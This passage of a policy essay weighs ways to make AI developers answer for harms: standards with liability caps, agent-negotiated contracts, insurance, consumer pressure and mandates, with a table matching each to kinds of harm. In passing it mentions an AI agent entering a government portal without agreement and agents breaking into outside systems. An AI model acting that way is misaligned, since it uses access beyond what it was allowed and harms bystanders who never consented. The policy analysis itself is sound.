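In one version, a regulator sets technical standards, and developers that meet them get immunity or a firm cap on their liability. This regulator could be private, like the body that oversees American securities brokers. In another, companies or a standards body agree on best practices, and developers that follow them are protected from suits. A start-up with a better method could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance, so the standard would be less likely to lock in an outdated safeguard.

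In the third version, AI systems acting for the developer and its customer would negotiate a contract setting out who pays for which losses, with stricter terms for a hospital than for a florist. Participating developers would be protected from tort suits. Customers would know in advance what they could recover, which Ball considers better than a legal system in which a few plaintiffs win huge awards.

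A reader replied that this overlooks people who never signed a contract. Services Australia, for example, had no agreement with OpenAI about the agent that entered its portal. If a careless developer is immune, a bystander bears the loss, even though the developer could have prevented it more easily. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. But neither party has much reason to offer outsiders generous compensation, so they would depend almost entirely on those minimum terms.

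A certificate might still be useful if legislators withdrew its protection from any developer that concealed an incident or deleted its logs, which would give companies a reason to disclose. Ball also recognizes that contracts would not suit catastrophes. For those he suggests specific technical standards or, eventually, collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

### Which channel could reach each harm

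The table considers how each channel might work if legislators adopted the proposals that strengthen it.

| Harm | Liability | Insurance | Consumer pressure | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into an outside system | Promising if the developer has to tell the victim, and near-miss damages could make a small claim worth bringing | Possible, because an insurer could require checks on internet access | Weak, because the victim is often not a customer | Strong, because logs and deadlines provide the missing evidence |
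| AI's part in an attack is unknown | Weak, because the victim does not know whom to sue | Helps victims through their own policies, but puts little pressure on developers | Weak, because buyers cannot see which models criminals use | Partial, because developers can monitor their own services but not downloaded models |
| A small bias affects millions of decisions | Weak for individuals, but a state or a class could sue over the totals | Weak, because few claims means little to price | Weak, because applicants do not choose the model | Strong, because auditors can compare large groups |
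| A model slowly changes its users | Weak, because no user can show what would have happened otherwise | Weak, because claims arrive too late to affect premiums | Weak, because users may not notice the change | Possible, because an agency can act on studies of whole groups |
| A catastrophe exceeds any company's assets | Weak unless near misses are common | Partial, because a mutual could inspect developers but would have only its policy limits at stake | Weak, because most victims are outsiders | Potentially strong, because a regulator can act first if it recognizes the danger |

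Slow effects on users are the hardest to address, because even a regulator would need evidence that perhaps nobody is collecting. DuPont's settlement over PFOA funded independent research on exposed residents, and AI developers could similarly pay for long-term studies of users who agree to take part. Researchers would need to begin while some people still use AI very little, because they will have no comparison group once nearly everyone depends on it.
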